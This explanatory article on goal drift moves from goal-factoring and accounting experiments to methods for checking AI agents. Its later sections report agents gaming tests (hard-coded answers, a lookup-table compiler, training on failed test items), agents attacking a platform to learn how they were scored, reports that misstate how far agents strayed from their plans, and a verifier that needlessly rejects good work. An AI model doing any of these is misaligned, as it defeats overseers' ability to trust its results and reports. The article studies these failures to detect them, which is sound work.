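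The researchers' main explanation is that the agents didn't work out everything the case required. When two of the models were given a list of steps known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. They could nearly always do the work once they knew what it was. The founder's problem was different, since she could name her three important tasks and still did the small ones.

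## How can people and organisations check that work still serves its purpose?

The founder had a list of priorities, but to stay on her important tasks she also needed a way to compare her current task with her reason for doing it. Rationalist writers have developed several methods for this, mostly from their own experience. Accounting researchers have tested others in experiments on managers and employees, who must also consider how someone else will judge their work.

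### Goal factoring

Goal factoring means listing the goals an activity serves and asking whether something else would serve them better. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, teaches it with a story about two people who want the last orange at a market. One needs the peel for mulled wine and the other wants to eat the fruit, so they can share it once someone asks why each of them wants it.

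CFAR's guide, *Goal Factoring*, gives a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose an activity, preferably one that is frequent, costly or hard to explain.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including that you should carry on as before.
3. List the goals the activity serves, including social ones such as status. Then imagine a magic button that would achieve everything on the list without the activity. If you would hesitate to press it, the list is missing something.
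4. Look for other ways to reach each goal, one goal at a time, and then try to combine them.
5. Imagine following the new plan. If it leaves a goal unmet, or includes something you know you would avoid, change it.

The founder's friend used goal factoring on a weekly group that he only sometimes enjoyed. He went to meet new people, learn interesting things and spend time with friends. After writing this down, he saw that no new people had come for more than six months, that he already knew most of what the others knew, and that the friends he liked best came less often. He left the group, which freed one evening a week.

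He had continued a sub-task after the reasons for it were gone. The group had changed slowly, unlike the electrode in the habit experiments, which was unplugged all at once, and he didn't notice how much the group had changed until he compared it with his list.

The method can also find a quicker way to do something that still has a purpose. CFAR's cofounder Valentine Smith was teaching, writing a dissertation and running seminars in two cities, and he resented the hours he spent grading. He listed what grading did for him, such as giving students feedback, motivating them and showing that he cared. When he imagined pressing the button, he hesitated, thought some more and ended with six goals. He then wrote down every alternative he could think of, including paying someone else to grade and assigning grades at random to see whether handling the complaints took less time than grading.

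None of these was perfect, but they made him notice that students also waited too long for feedback. He started having students solve one problem at a time in black pen. After about ten minutes, they switched to red pen and corrected their own work against a solution on the board. After a few adjustments, this method met all six goals and took much less of his time.

The button test sometimes shows that an activity is worth keeping. One amateur footballer listed exercise, fun and company as his reasons for playing, and could think of better ways to get all three. But he felt uneasy about quitting. He realised that he also liked competing when little was at stake, working as a team and seeing himself improve, so he kept playing.

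A person could abuse this step by adding goals until any activity looks worthwhile. The founder, for example, might say that her small tasks kept her "on top of things". As a partial safeguard, CFAR's guide suggests distinguishing between wanting to do something and wanting to appear to do it, and writing down the one you actually want. If the founder wrote "feel that I am making progress" instead of "make progress", she would find the small tasks harder to defend.

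### Asking what the goal is, and why

A quicker method is to stop and ask, "What's my goal?" Good times to ask are at the start of a project or a week, when a step has taken surprisingly long, or when you have a nagging feeling that you are doing the wrong thing. Sometimes asking is enough, for example when someone stuck on a puzzle game asks and then starts looking for the exit.

It helps to ask "What do I want?" separately, because what you want may be out of your control, while a goal is usually something narrower that you can work on. Suppose the founder wants financial security, and her goal for the next three months is to find ten paying customers. If she thinks only about the goal, she may reach it by selling at a loss. She still needs the goal, though, because she won't know what to do next if she thinks only about security.

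She can keep asking why to get from a task to a terminal goal. The table shows how this might go if she is changing the colour of a button on her website.

| What she is doing | Why | Does the reason hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the colour of the sign-up button | To get more people to sign up | Perhaps slightly |
| Getting more people to sign up | To find customers who will pay | No, because none of the last 200 people who signed up has paid |
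| Finding customers who will pay | To earn a living from the company | Yes |
| Earning a living from the company | To be free to choose her own work | Yes |

If she asks why she wants to be free to choose her work and can say only that she does, she probably wants it for its own sake. More importantly, she has discovered that the second reason is false. She would have missed this if she had gone straight from the button to "it helps the company".

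Even if every reason held, the button might be a poor use of her time, so she should also ask what else would achieve the same thing. The answers depend on where in the chain she asks. Other small changes to the page could replace a new colour, and phoning potential buyers could replace collecting sign-ups. At the top of the chain, she might consider taking a different job, which is worth doing occasionally but won't help her plan the week.

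These questions don't help much if the answers are vague. The founder's friend illustrates this with a monkey that gets a reward for each coconut it brings you. You want large coconuts but don't say so. The monkey finds that it can carry two half-size coconuts instead of one large one, then looks for smaller ones, until it is bringing you coconuts the size of a coin. He advises being specific with other people and with yourself. He also warns about words such as "health" and "progress", which people approve of without having anything definite in mind. Someone who sets out to "get healthy" may end up only trying to lose weight.

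A specific instruction makes it easier to see whether someone has done what you asked, but you still have to check that what you asked for serves your aim. For example, if you ask for coconuts above a certain width, you may get large rotten ones.

### Salamon's list

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon argues that people mostly "just do things" and lists eight useful habits that they don't perform automatically. The table pairs each habit with something the founder might do.

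| Habit | What the founder might do |
|---|---|
| Ask what you are trying to achieve | Write down "ten paying customers in three months" |
| Ask how you would know you had achieved it, and how to track progress | Count the people who have paid |
| Be curious about anything that would help | Wonder why people sign up but don't pay |
| Gather that information | Ask other founders how they found their first customers |
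| Test many methods, including unfamiliar ones | Try phone calls, a trade fair and a lower price |
| Put most of the remaining effort into whatever works best | Call people every morning, if calls work best |
| Make sure the goal is really yours, and settle doubts in advance | Decide whether she wants to run a company at all |
| Use your surroundings and other people to stay motivated | Tell her friend each evening whom she called |

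In 2026, chrislakin extended the list for people trying to improve their mental or emotional lives. The additions include copying someone similar who has already solved the problem, and checking months or years later whether life has improved. For example, a person who pays for dating coaching should check whether it led to a happy relationship. The same post suggests that people who download Duolingo to "learn Chinese" may really want something else, which is close to Hanson's objection about hidden purposes.

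Salamon doubts that understanding such a list is enough to make anyone follow it. The last habit may therefore matter most for the founder, who admitted what she was doing only when someone else asked.

### One working week

Suppose the founder writes down how she spent a 40-hour week and applies goal factoring to each activity.

| Activity | Hours | Goals it serves | New plan | New hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
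| Small website fixes | 14 | Looking credible to buyers, feeling that she is getting somewhere | Fix only what buyers complain about | 4 |
| Email | 10 | Keeping users happy, learning what confuses them | Write standard replies to common questions | 8 |
| Bookkeeping | 6 | Paying the right tax, knowing how much money is left | Pay a bookkeeper and read the summary | 1 |
| Weekly founders' meetup | 4 | Meeting investors | Have dinner with two friends from the group | 2 |
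| Calls to possible buyers | 6 | Finding customers who will pay | Make more calls | 25 |

The button test matters most for the meetup. She hasn't met an investor there for months, but she hesitates to press the button because she would miss two of the people. Once she adds them to the list, dinner is a better way to see them. She would press the button for the calls too, because she dislikes making them, but she can't think of a better way to find customers.

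The last step of goal factoring should make her doubt this plan. She has been avoiding the phone, so she is unlikely to spend 25 hours on it next week. It would be more realistic to book ten hours of calls in advance, so that people expect to hear from her.

On Monday she writes down what she wants to be true by Friday, for example that two people have agreed to pay for a trial. If she is adjusting the website on Wednesday, she asks herself what her goal is. On Friday she counts the people who agreed to pay. If she counted calls instead, she might start calling people who are pleasant to talk to but will never buy anything.

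### How good is the evidence for these methods?

Support for goal factoring comes mainly from people who have used it. CFAR rates the technique "anecdotally strong" and says it does not derive from any particular body of psychological research. According to the *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), techniques with this rating "generally have little or no formal research behind them", but CFAR has refined them using feedback from participants.

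CFAR says that goal factoring has helped many of its alumni. But people who attend a workshop on reasoning probably already want to change how they make decisions, and those who benefited may be more likely to say so. Any quiet hour spent thinking about their plans might also have helped them. The handbook compares learning from its text alone to reading about how to swing a tennis racket, and says that CFAR doesn't know what happens when people who learn this way practise the techniques.

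The research that CFAR recommends alongside goal factoring supports it only indirectly. One article discusses narrow framing, which means considering each decision in isolation. For example, a person may work hard to save $50 in one place and waste hundreds of dollars in another. Goal factoring might solve this problem, but the article doesn't show that it does. In 1995, Kennon Sheldon and Tim Kasser found that people whose everyday goals fit their larger goals tended to have greater well-being. This is a correlation, and happier people may find it easier to work toward what they care about.

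CFAR also says that people quickly get better at thinking of new ideas if they practise, which would help them search for alternatives. But the study it describes found that the share of children who scored as "creative geniuses" fell from 98% in kindergarten to 10% by ninth grade, which doesn't show whether practice helps.

Naming a goal may not be enough. In the restaurant experiments, people chose differently when a different quality was shown as a number, but their stated priorities did not change. They could have answered "What's my goal?" correctly and still chosen badly. Methods that make a person compare the activity with the goal, such as goal factoring, seem more promising than asking the question alone.

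Still, the methods take little effort, and a person can test them by keeping a record. If the founder notes what she did and how many customers she gained in weeks with and without a review, after a few months she will have some evidence of whether the review helps her. That evidence will be weak, partly because she might skip the review in her worst weeks.

### Choosing a strategy or just discussing it

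The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured its progress by cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Its employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. An article in the NZ Herald argues that the bank never had a cross-selling strategy, only a cross-selling measure that people mistook for one. It recommends loosening the link between measures and pay, having the people who carry out a strategy help to create it, and using several measures, which reduced surrogation in 2012 experiments by Choi and colleagues.

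The last recommendation draws on an experiment in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013). Managers who selected the strategy themselves were less likely to confuse it with its measures, an error called surrogation. The researchers expected deliberation to explain part of the benefit, because people normally think through the options before they choose, but deliberating about the strategy did not reduce surrogation.

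University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* relays the advice that briefings and signs around the building are not enough, and that companies need to involve people in developing the strategy. This advice is looser than the experimental result, which was that deliberating about a strategy without choosing it didn't help. A company could follow the advice by inviting its staff to months of workshops, and still leave the decision to the executives.

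It is also hard to reconcile deliberation's failure to help with the brain-imaging study by Black and colleagues, in which people who took longer to respond surrogated less. Perhaps extra thought helps only when a person is using the measure, not when they discuss strategy beforehand.

Letting people choose has limits. Most employees can't choose their company's strategy, though a team might choose how to pursue its part of it. Choosing the strategy also wouldn't have stopped Wells Fargo employees who knowingly opened false accounts to meet a quota, since they understood what customers wanted. The founder had chosen her own strategy but still drifted to easier tasks.

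### Explanations that the boss reads

People may also focus on a measure because they expect their boss to judge them by it. One company rated its IT support staff by the number of requests they closed, and found that they picked the easy ones while difficult requests sometimes waited for weeks. It then asked them for short daily reports on their work. Someone who had closed few requests could now explain that a hard one had taken all afternoon, and the staff no longer felt they had to pick the easy ones.

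Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes an experiment in which Jeremiah Bentley tested this idea, called narrative reporting, with experienced chess players. Some acted as employees and others as bosses. The employees studied chess positions and bet on whether white or black would win. For each position they also saw the material count, a simple measure of which side has more valuable pieces left. It ignores where the pieces stand, which can matter just as much.

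Bentley had a better measure, the score a chess program gives to the whole position. In one game the program's score was 4.34 and the material count was 4. In another the score was 4.36 but the material count was 0, because the advantage came entirely from where the pieces stood. A good player should bet about the same on both. Bentley therefore measured bias as

bias = average bet when the advantage is in material − average bet when it is in position

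For example, a player who bets 8 on the first kind of game and 5 on the second has a bias of 3.

The employees judged ten positions in each of three rounds. In the first and third rounds, they bet for themselves. In the second, they bet for a boss, who compared four employees and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the program's scores or the results. All the employees wrote a few sentences to explain each bet, but only half knew that the boss would read the explanations in the second round.

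Employees whose boss wouldn't read their explanations became more biased toward material when they bet for the boss. They stayed biased in the last round, when they had nothing to gain from the bias, so they seem to have come to believe in the measure. Employees whose boss would read their explanations bet much as they had before, and didn't become more biased afterwards.

Both groups wrote explanations, so writing alone didn't protect people from the pressure. They apparently needed to know that the person judging them would see a good reason for a bet that looked bad on the simple measure. A company that collects reports but never reads them should therefore expect little benefit. Reports also take time to write and read, so the article suggests using them mainly when a company introduces a new measure or bonus.

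It is less clear whether this would help the founder. She had no boss, and the chess players needed explanations mainly because they had a boss. Her friend's questions might instead work by making her compare what she did with what she had planned.

### Justifying the decision by its purpose

The wording of the request for an explanation may matter too. In *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, He, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 82 business professionals studying accountancy in China to estimate a subsidiary's next annual profit and recommend how much of $2 million its parent company should invest in it. Half saw the subsidiary's past results in dollars, such as 1,630,000, and half saw them in millions, such as 1.63. The unit shouldn't affect the decision, but people often pay more attention to the size of the number than to the unit.

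The researchers told all participants that the company's aim was to maximise profit. They then asked some to justify the process they had used, and others to justify how their decision helped the company achieve its aim. Participants who wrote the best 10% of justifications would receive a bonus of about $14.

| What participants had to justify | Average investment, results in dollars | Average investment, results in millions | Difference |
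|---|---|---|---|
| The process they used | $1,397,143 | $1,174,762 | $222,381 |
| How the decision served the company's aim | $1,206,100 | $1,278,000 | −$71,900 |

People who had to justify their process invested more when the numbers looked bigger. Among people who had to justify the decision by the company's aim, the difference was small enough to be chance. This second group also wrote about a wider range of things. Past results made up 53% of the references the researchers counted in their answers, compared with 72% in the process group. Some of that gap may just reflect the question, since people describing their process will naturally mention the figures they used.

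In a second experiment, 391 people with accounting experience rated a subsidiary's prospects from 0 to 100. There were two versions of its accounts, both showing the same latest profit. In the weaker version, selling and administrative costs had risen sharply, but a large one-off gain from selling assets offset the increase. People who had to justify their process rated the two versions about equally. Those who had to justify their judgment in terms of the company's aim tended to rate the healthier version higher, but the difference was not clearly significant.

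The evidence from both experiments is only suggestive. He and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The p-values for whether the type of justification mattered were 0.032 for the profit estimates, 0.050 for the investments and 0.063 for the second experiment. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double these values, putting all three above the usual threshold of 0.05.

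If the result holds up, a manager would do better to ask "How does this help?" than "How did you do this?", which may get a careful account of the wrong work. Everyone in the experiments knew the company's aim, but that was apparently not enough to prevent the mistake.

### Letting managers change the measures

A company can also let its managers revise the measures. Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023), in *Reducing strategy surrogation*, tested this in an experiment on decisions about investing in new products. Its four conditions varied whether the measurement system was flexible and how much the business environment changed.

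The UNSW BusinessThink interview *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, managers with a flexible measurement system can add a measure of new services. The researchers interviewed think such a system helps mainly by inviting managers to ask whether a measure still fits, which reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different things.

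According to *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was more dynamic and when investing in one thing meant giving up another. In a stable business, managers may have little reason to question their measures even if they are free to change them.

Flexibility could also make drift worse outside the laboratory. Managers whose bonuses depend on a measure have a reason to replace it with one that is easier to meet, and they can justify the change by saying that the market has changed. A company could reduce this risk by letting managers propose new measures but requiring approval from someone with no stake in the bonus. That person would need to ask how the new measure serves the strategy before seeing which managers would score better on it.

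## How can an AI agent's work be checked against its assigned goal?

In the fund-manager simulation, researchers could calculate drift scores because they had decided in advance which stocks were right. Someone who gives an agent a real job usually doesn't have the right answers in advance, and may not have time to read everything the agent produces. They can still write down what counts as finished, supervise the agent while it works, and test the result. Instructions take little effort to write, but the agent may not follow them. A test at the end is harder to ignore but may come too late to prevent damage.

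### Writing down what counts as finished

An agent told to "improve performance" can't tell when it is done. *Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, recommends defining six things. The table applies them to the guide's example, an online shop with a slow checkout.

| Part of the goal | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 95% of checkout requests take less than 120 milliseconds |
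| Proof | The result of the checkout speed test |
| Constraints | The tests of correct behaviour still pass |
| Boundaries | Use only the checkout program, the speed test's data and related tests |
| Choosing the next step | After each attempt, record what changed, what the speed test showed and what to try next |
| When to give up | If the speed test can't run or no valid options remain, report what you tried and what you need |

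An agent must keep working if it has only cut the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it has reached the target of under 120 but broken the checkout. OpenAI also warns against goals that are too narrow or too broad. "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault lies in another program, and "improve the whole system" is too broad for anyone to check whether the agent has done it.

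The criteria can also stop an agent from claiming too much. In another of OpenAI's examples, Codex tried to reproduce the results of a finance paper, but the original random seeds and training data were unavailable. The goal required Codex to report separately what it had reproduced and what it had only approximated, so it couldn't present a close match as a full reproduction.

The checkout goal lets the agent use the speed test's data but still doesn't forbid changing it, so the agent could reach 120 milliseconds by giving the test smaller orders to process. Anthropic's instructions for a similar feature in its coding agent, Claude Code, recommend listing anything that must not change, such as other test files, but whoever writes the list has to anticipate the loophole.

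Neither company reports a controlled test of this advice. The closest evidence comes from the simulated patient cases, where two models did far better when given lists of steps known to work. But those lists described how to do the job, and a person who only knows what the finished work should look like couldn't have written them.

### Deciding whether the work meets the criteria

Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when a person would have called it mediocre. The company therefore uses a separate model to judge the work.

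In Claude Code, each time the agent finishes a stretch of work, a small model judges whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent continues, with the checker's reason as guidance. This should help with agents that stop too early. But the checker can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what the agent has shown in the conversation and would miss a broken page that the agent never displayed.

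Anthropic tried a more thorough version on an agent building a program for making video games. Before each stage, the builder and an evaluator agreed on criteria for calling it done. The level editor stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would. An agent working alone from the same one-sentence request produced a program that looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The version with an evaluator produced a playable game and cost more than 20 times as much. This was a single comparison, and the version with an evaluator also had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so it is hard to say how much the criteria contributed.

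The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems, then concluded that they didn't matter. An engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable, and even then it missed bugs in parts of the program it hadn't explored.

### Reminding the agent of its goal

An agent can stop acting on a written goal that is still in its record. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a second agent that tracks requirements and earlier attempts and decides when to remind the working agent of them. Timing matters because the working agent often already has the information.

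Some agents also find the information a task needs but don't act on it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop, where they had to look up information and then change a record, for example by cancelling an order. They made 88 to 98% of the necessary lookups, however long the task was. But in 42% of the tasks that required changes, the basic agent finished without making any. A new memory system reduced this to 16%. A reminder for such an agent should probably name the next action, since the agent already has the facts.

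Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, argues that drift includes at least two failures that need different repairs. Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's order for a blue lamp. In what Arjmandi calls commitment drift, the goal may no longer be in the text the agent is working from after a long exchange about delivery times, so the agent cancels nothing. In binding drift, the agent is still trying to cancel an order but has lost the connection between the goal and the blue lamp, so it cancels an order for a green lamp instead.

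To repair an absent goal, ordinary software stores the plan and keeps directing the agent to it. To repair a disconnected goal, the software shows the goal next to the thing it refers to, in the same place at every step. Arjmandi built both repairs into an agent that plays puzzle games, then switched them off in turn. Without the stored plan, the agent's rate of abandoning its plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while binding errors stayed at 0.00. Switching off the goal display changed neither score.

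The design nearly guarantees this result. An agent without a stored plan has no plan to abandon, so Arjmandi scored it against the plan that the full system would have made, which the agent never saw. Binding errors couldn't appear because ordinary code identified the object the agent had clicked on and caught any mismatch. The main comparison also comes from one game, with only two usable scores for the agent without a stored plan, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The distinction is still useful without the experiment, because repeating "cancel the order" won't help an agent that is about to cancel the wrong order.

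### A supervisor that decides when to step in

Shen and colleagues trained a supervising model, which they call a steering agent, to intervene only when it is likely to make a difference. In their main experiment, it watches a worker agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. After each of the worker's steps:

1. The steering agent reads the question and everything the worker has done so far.
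2. It gives a yes-or-no judgment of whether the worker's next action will strongly affect the final result. This takes about 0.3 seconds, because the model has to produce only one word.
3. If the judgment is no, the worker carries on.
4. If it is yes, the steering agent reasons about what is going wrong and writes a note of one to three sentences, such as a suggestion for the next search. This takes about 30 seconds.
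5. The worker sees the note for its next action only.

The judgment in step 2 is really a number, because a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The chance of stepping in follows from

odds of stepping in = (probability of "yes" / probability of "no") / threshold

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2. The odds that the supervisor steps in are 3 to 1 (a 75% chance) with a threshold of 1, and 1 to 3 (a 25% chance) with a threshold of 9. A user can therefore raise the threshold to make the supervisor step in less often, without retraining it.

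The supervisor doesn't have to decide whether the worker has drifted, because a worker that has drifted may be about to return to its goal on its own, and one that is still on track may face a choice that decides the outcome.

In training, the researchers take a point partway through a run and let the worker continue from there twice without a note. They also let it continue twice after each of four different notes. Suppose the final answers score 0.4 on average without a note, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the four notes. The two parts of the supervisor learn different things from these scores:

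- The yes-or-no judgment learns from how much the notes changed the result in either direction, which here is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.2. It learns to rank points with a large change above points with a small one.
- The note-writing part learns which notes helped. The five scores average 0.48, so training makes notes like the first two more likely and notes like the last two less likely.

The worker itself doesn't change.

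Shen and colleagues compared steering against two alternatives, a plan written before the work and a review of the answer afterward. The same model supervised in all three cases. Without supervision, the worker averaged 42.7 out of 100 across seven sets of questions, scored by word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Supervision | Change in score, untrained supervisor | Change in score, trained supervisor | Worker's steps per question, trained supervisor |
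|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the work | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| Steering during the work | +1.84 | +6.66 | 6.2 |
| Review after the work | −1.1 | +2.2 | 6.8 |

The trained steering agent stepped in only 0.93 times per question on average, and the worker needed slightly fewer steps than it did alone (6.4). The advantage of steering is less clear without training. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, untrained planning gained 2.3 points and untrained steering gained 1.6. Trained steering still gained the most, at 6.8 points.

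Some of the improvement may come from ordinary help with the task. The supervisor was a stronger model than the worker, and its notes could contain the exact search to run. When it intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.11 points, which seems like a lot for correcting occasional drift. But the planner and the reviewer used the same stronger model, so the model's strength doesn't explain why steering beat them.

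The trained supervisor also raised the scores of three workers it had not trained with, by 5.9 to 15.8 points, and it improved results on two of three harder sets of questions that required searching the web. All of the workers were small, older models, so current agents may have less to gain. The training also needs questions with known answers, so it would be hard to repeat for work whose quality nobody can score.

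### Checkers that drift

A checker can also drift from its purpose. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a verifier kept rejecting answers that were already good enough. Each rejection can look like reasonable caution, just as each of the founder's small tasks looked like reasonable work.

The researchers then added their steering agent to a team of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and an agent that wrote the final answer. Whenever one agent passed work to another, the steering agent could let it through, attach a note or send it back. Without steering, the team scored 42.5 and took 9.2 turns per question.

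| How often the steering agent stepped in | Untrained: change in score | Untrained: turns per question | Trained: change in score | Trained: turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On about a quarter of turns | −1.04 | 13.5 | +3.90 | 10.4 |
| Whenever work changed hands | −7.14 | 24.1 | +5.34 | 11.9 |

An untrained supervisor that had to respond every time more than doubled the team's work and made its answers worse. It probably sent back a lot of work that was good enough. Training the supervisor on the final answers largely fixed this, because it earned no reward for sending work back unless the answer improved.

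A simpler protection is to limit the number of rejections. In the single-worker experiment, the reviewer could reject an answer three times, after which the latest answer stood. This reduces the damage from an overly strict checker, but it wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's evaluator, which approved too much. A person has to compare some of a checker's decisions with their own to find out whether it is too strict or too lenient.

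### Asking the agent what its goal is

It is as easy to ask an agent what its goal is as it is to ask oneself. But in the fund-manager simulation, some agents named the right goal and didn't pursue it, and broader studies give little reason to trust what models say about their own behaviour.

In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models' descriptions of how they handle everyday tasks matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human raters and a judging model broadly agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' ratings of their own caution had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings.

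When models answer questions about themselves, they may be describing AI systems in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself correlated at 0.24 with its behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.35 with that same behaviour. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent.

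These studies are about general habits. An agent should find it easier to answer a question about its current task, because the goal is normally in its record. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a model's stated intentions did predict its behaviour when it had stated them in the same session and could still see them, possibly because reading them influenced what it did next. If so, asking an agent for its goal may help keep it on track, but its answer is weak evidence that it was on track before.

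An agent's final report has a similar problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of their actions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report shifted back toward the plan. Someone who relies on the report is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has departed from its plan.

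An agent's statements are more useful when they can be compared with something else. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that compares the intent an agent declares for an action with the action's effects. If an agent declares that it is only reading a file and the file then changes, the system can detect the contradiction. But an agent could still give a plausible reason for an action that serves some other purpose.

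### Looking inside the model

An agent that goes the wrong way may have the wrong goal, misunderstand its situation or plan badly. These problems can look the same from the outside. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate them by comparing an agent's moves with information inside the model. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a whole grid of squares as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

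In one version, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was pursuing a familiar sub-task that didn't help it reach the goal.

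The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it identified roughly 70 to 75% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. For example, an agent might move left because its internal map puts the goal to the left of where it really is. This agent is still pursuing its goal, so reminding it to reach the goal wouldn't help. It is closer to Arjmandi's case of a goal that is no longer connected to its object.

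The share of wrong moves explained this way ranged from 88% in fairly open grids to 37% in the most maze-like ones. Some matches were probably luck, because there are only four possible moves and more than one may lead toward the goal. It is also unclear whether the agent uses the map the probe finds. When the researchers altered the model's activity at a single layer, its moves didn't reliably change.

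The method would be harder to use on ordinary work. A classifier can learn to find the location of a goal square, but it is much less obvious what it should look for when the goal is a useful report. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't give customers.

### Testing the finished work

A final test measures the result, regardless of what the agent intended or reported. But an agent that can see the test may try to pass it instead of doing the job, which is a form of reward hacking. For example, if a program is supposed to double numbers and the test enters 3 and expects 6, the agent can pass by writing a program that always returns 6.

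One remedy is to keep some tests hidden. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents received a written specification and tests of individual features. The hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering, joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test used all of them in one query. The researchers calculated

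reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. For those over 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but neither stronger models nor more attempts eliminated the gap.

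The name of this score is a little misleading, because the score doesn't distinguish hacks from honest failures. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. An agent that honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together can get the same score. The customer has a broken program in both cases, but a more detailed specification might help the honest agent and would do little to prevent the lookup table.

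*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes cheating easier to identify by making honest success impossible. Its tests contradict the written specification, so any program that passes them must violate the specification. For example, the specification might describe addition while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. The agent should report the faulty test. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set of these tasks. According to *EPISTEME*, the instructions in another set also told the agent to make the tests pass. An agent that adapted its code to a faulty test was therefore following at least part of its instructions, which makes this easier to excuse than editing the test file.

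Hidden tests also miss some cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and hid up to ten tests for each. They also looked for changes to the test files and had language models review the code. On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear reward hacking was rare, at 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex, 2.1% for Claude Code and 0.7% for Google's Gemini CLI. The tests for the other nine problems rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The sample is small, but the result suggests that faulty tests encourage cheating.

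Gabor and colleagues found that the hidden tests went wrong in several ways:

- Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general.
- Some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.
- Some attempts at cheating failed even the visible tests, so a reviewer who looked only at successful work would have missed them.

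GPT-5 was a better judge. On the problems with sound tests, it caught every known case and raised one false alarm. But there were only 12 known cases across all the problems, and people mostly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had already flagged. Cheating that every method missed would not appear in these figures.

A hidden test can also stop being fair if the agent can use it repeatedly. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that could test their work and try again. None of them hacked on a set of competition maths problems. On another test, an automatic check flagged most runs for hacking, and auditors agreed with most of the flags. Across the tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances of hacking per run and Kimi K3 averaged 0.8. When they hacked, they nearly always read which test items had failed, wrote training examples to cover those items and ran the test again.

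The two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1 instances. They usually repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the best score. That score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the founder's top-scoring project tends to be worse than it looks. A test the agents had never used would give a fairer estimate in both cases.

Agents may also try to find out how a test works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a security evaluation that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

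Even a secret test covers only what its author thought to include, and it runs too late to prevent some mistakes. If an agent cancels the wrong customer's order for a lamp, a final test may reveal the error, but someone else may have bought the last lamp by then.

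## How often should one check, and when should the goal itself change?

Checking takes time away from the work. If the founder stopped every ten minutes to ask whether her sales calls served their purpose, she would make few calls, and she might talk herself out of the ones she dislikes. But if she never asked, she could spend months selling a product that nobody wants.

### Why plans should resist reconsideration

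The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that people need plans because thinking takes them time and effort. An ideal agent, for which thinking takes neither, can work out the best action afresh at every moment. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for planning ahead. Deciding early lets people think when they have time, so that they can act when they don't. It also lets them coordinate: if Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday, his spouse can arrange to meet him. He loses both benefits if he reopens the question every hour.

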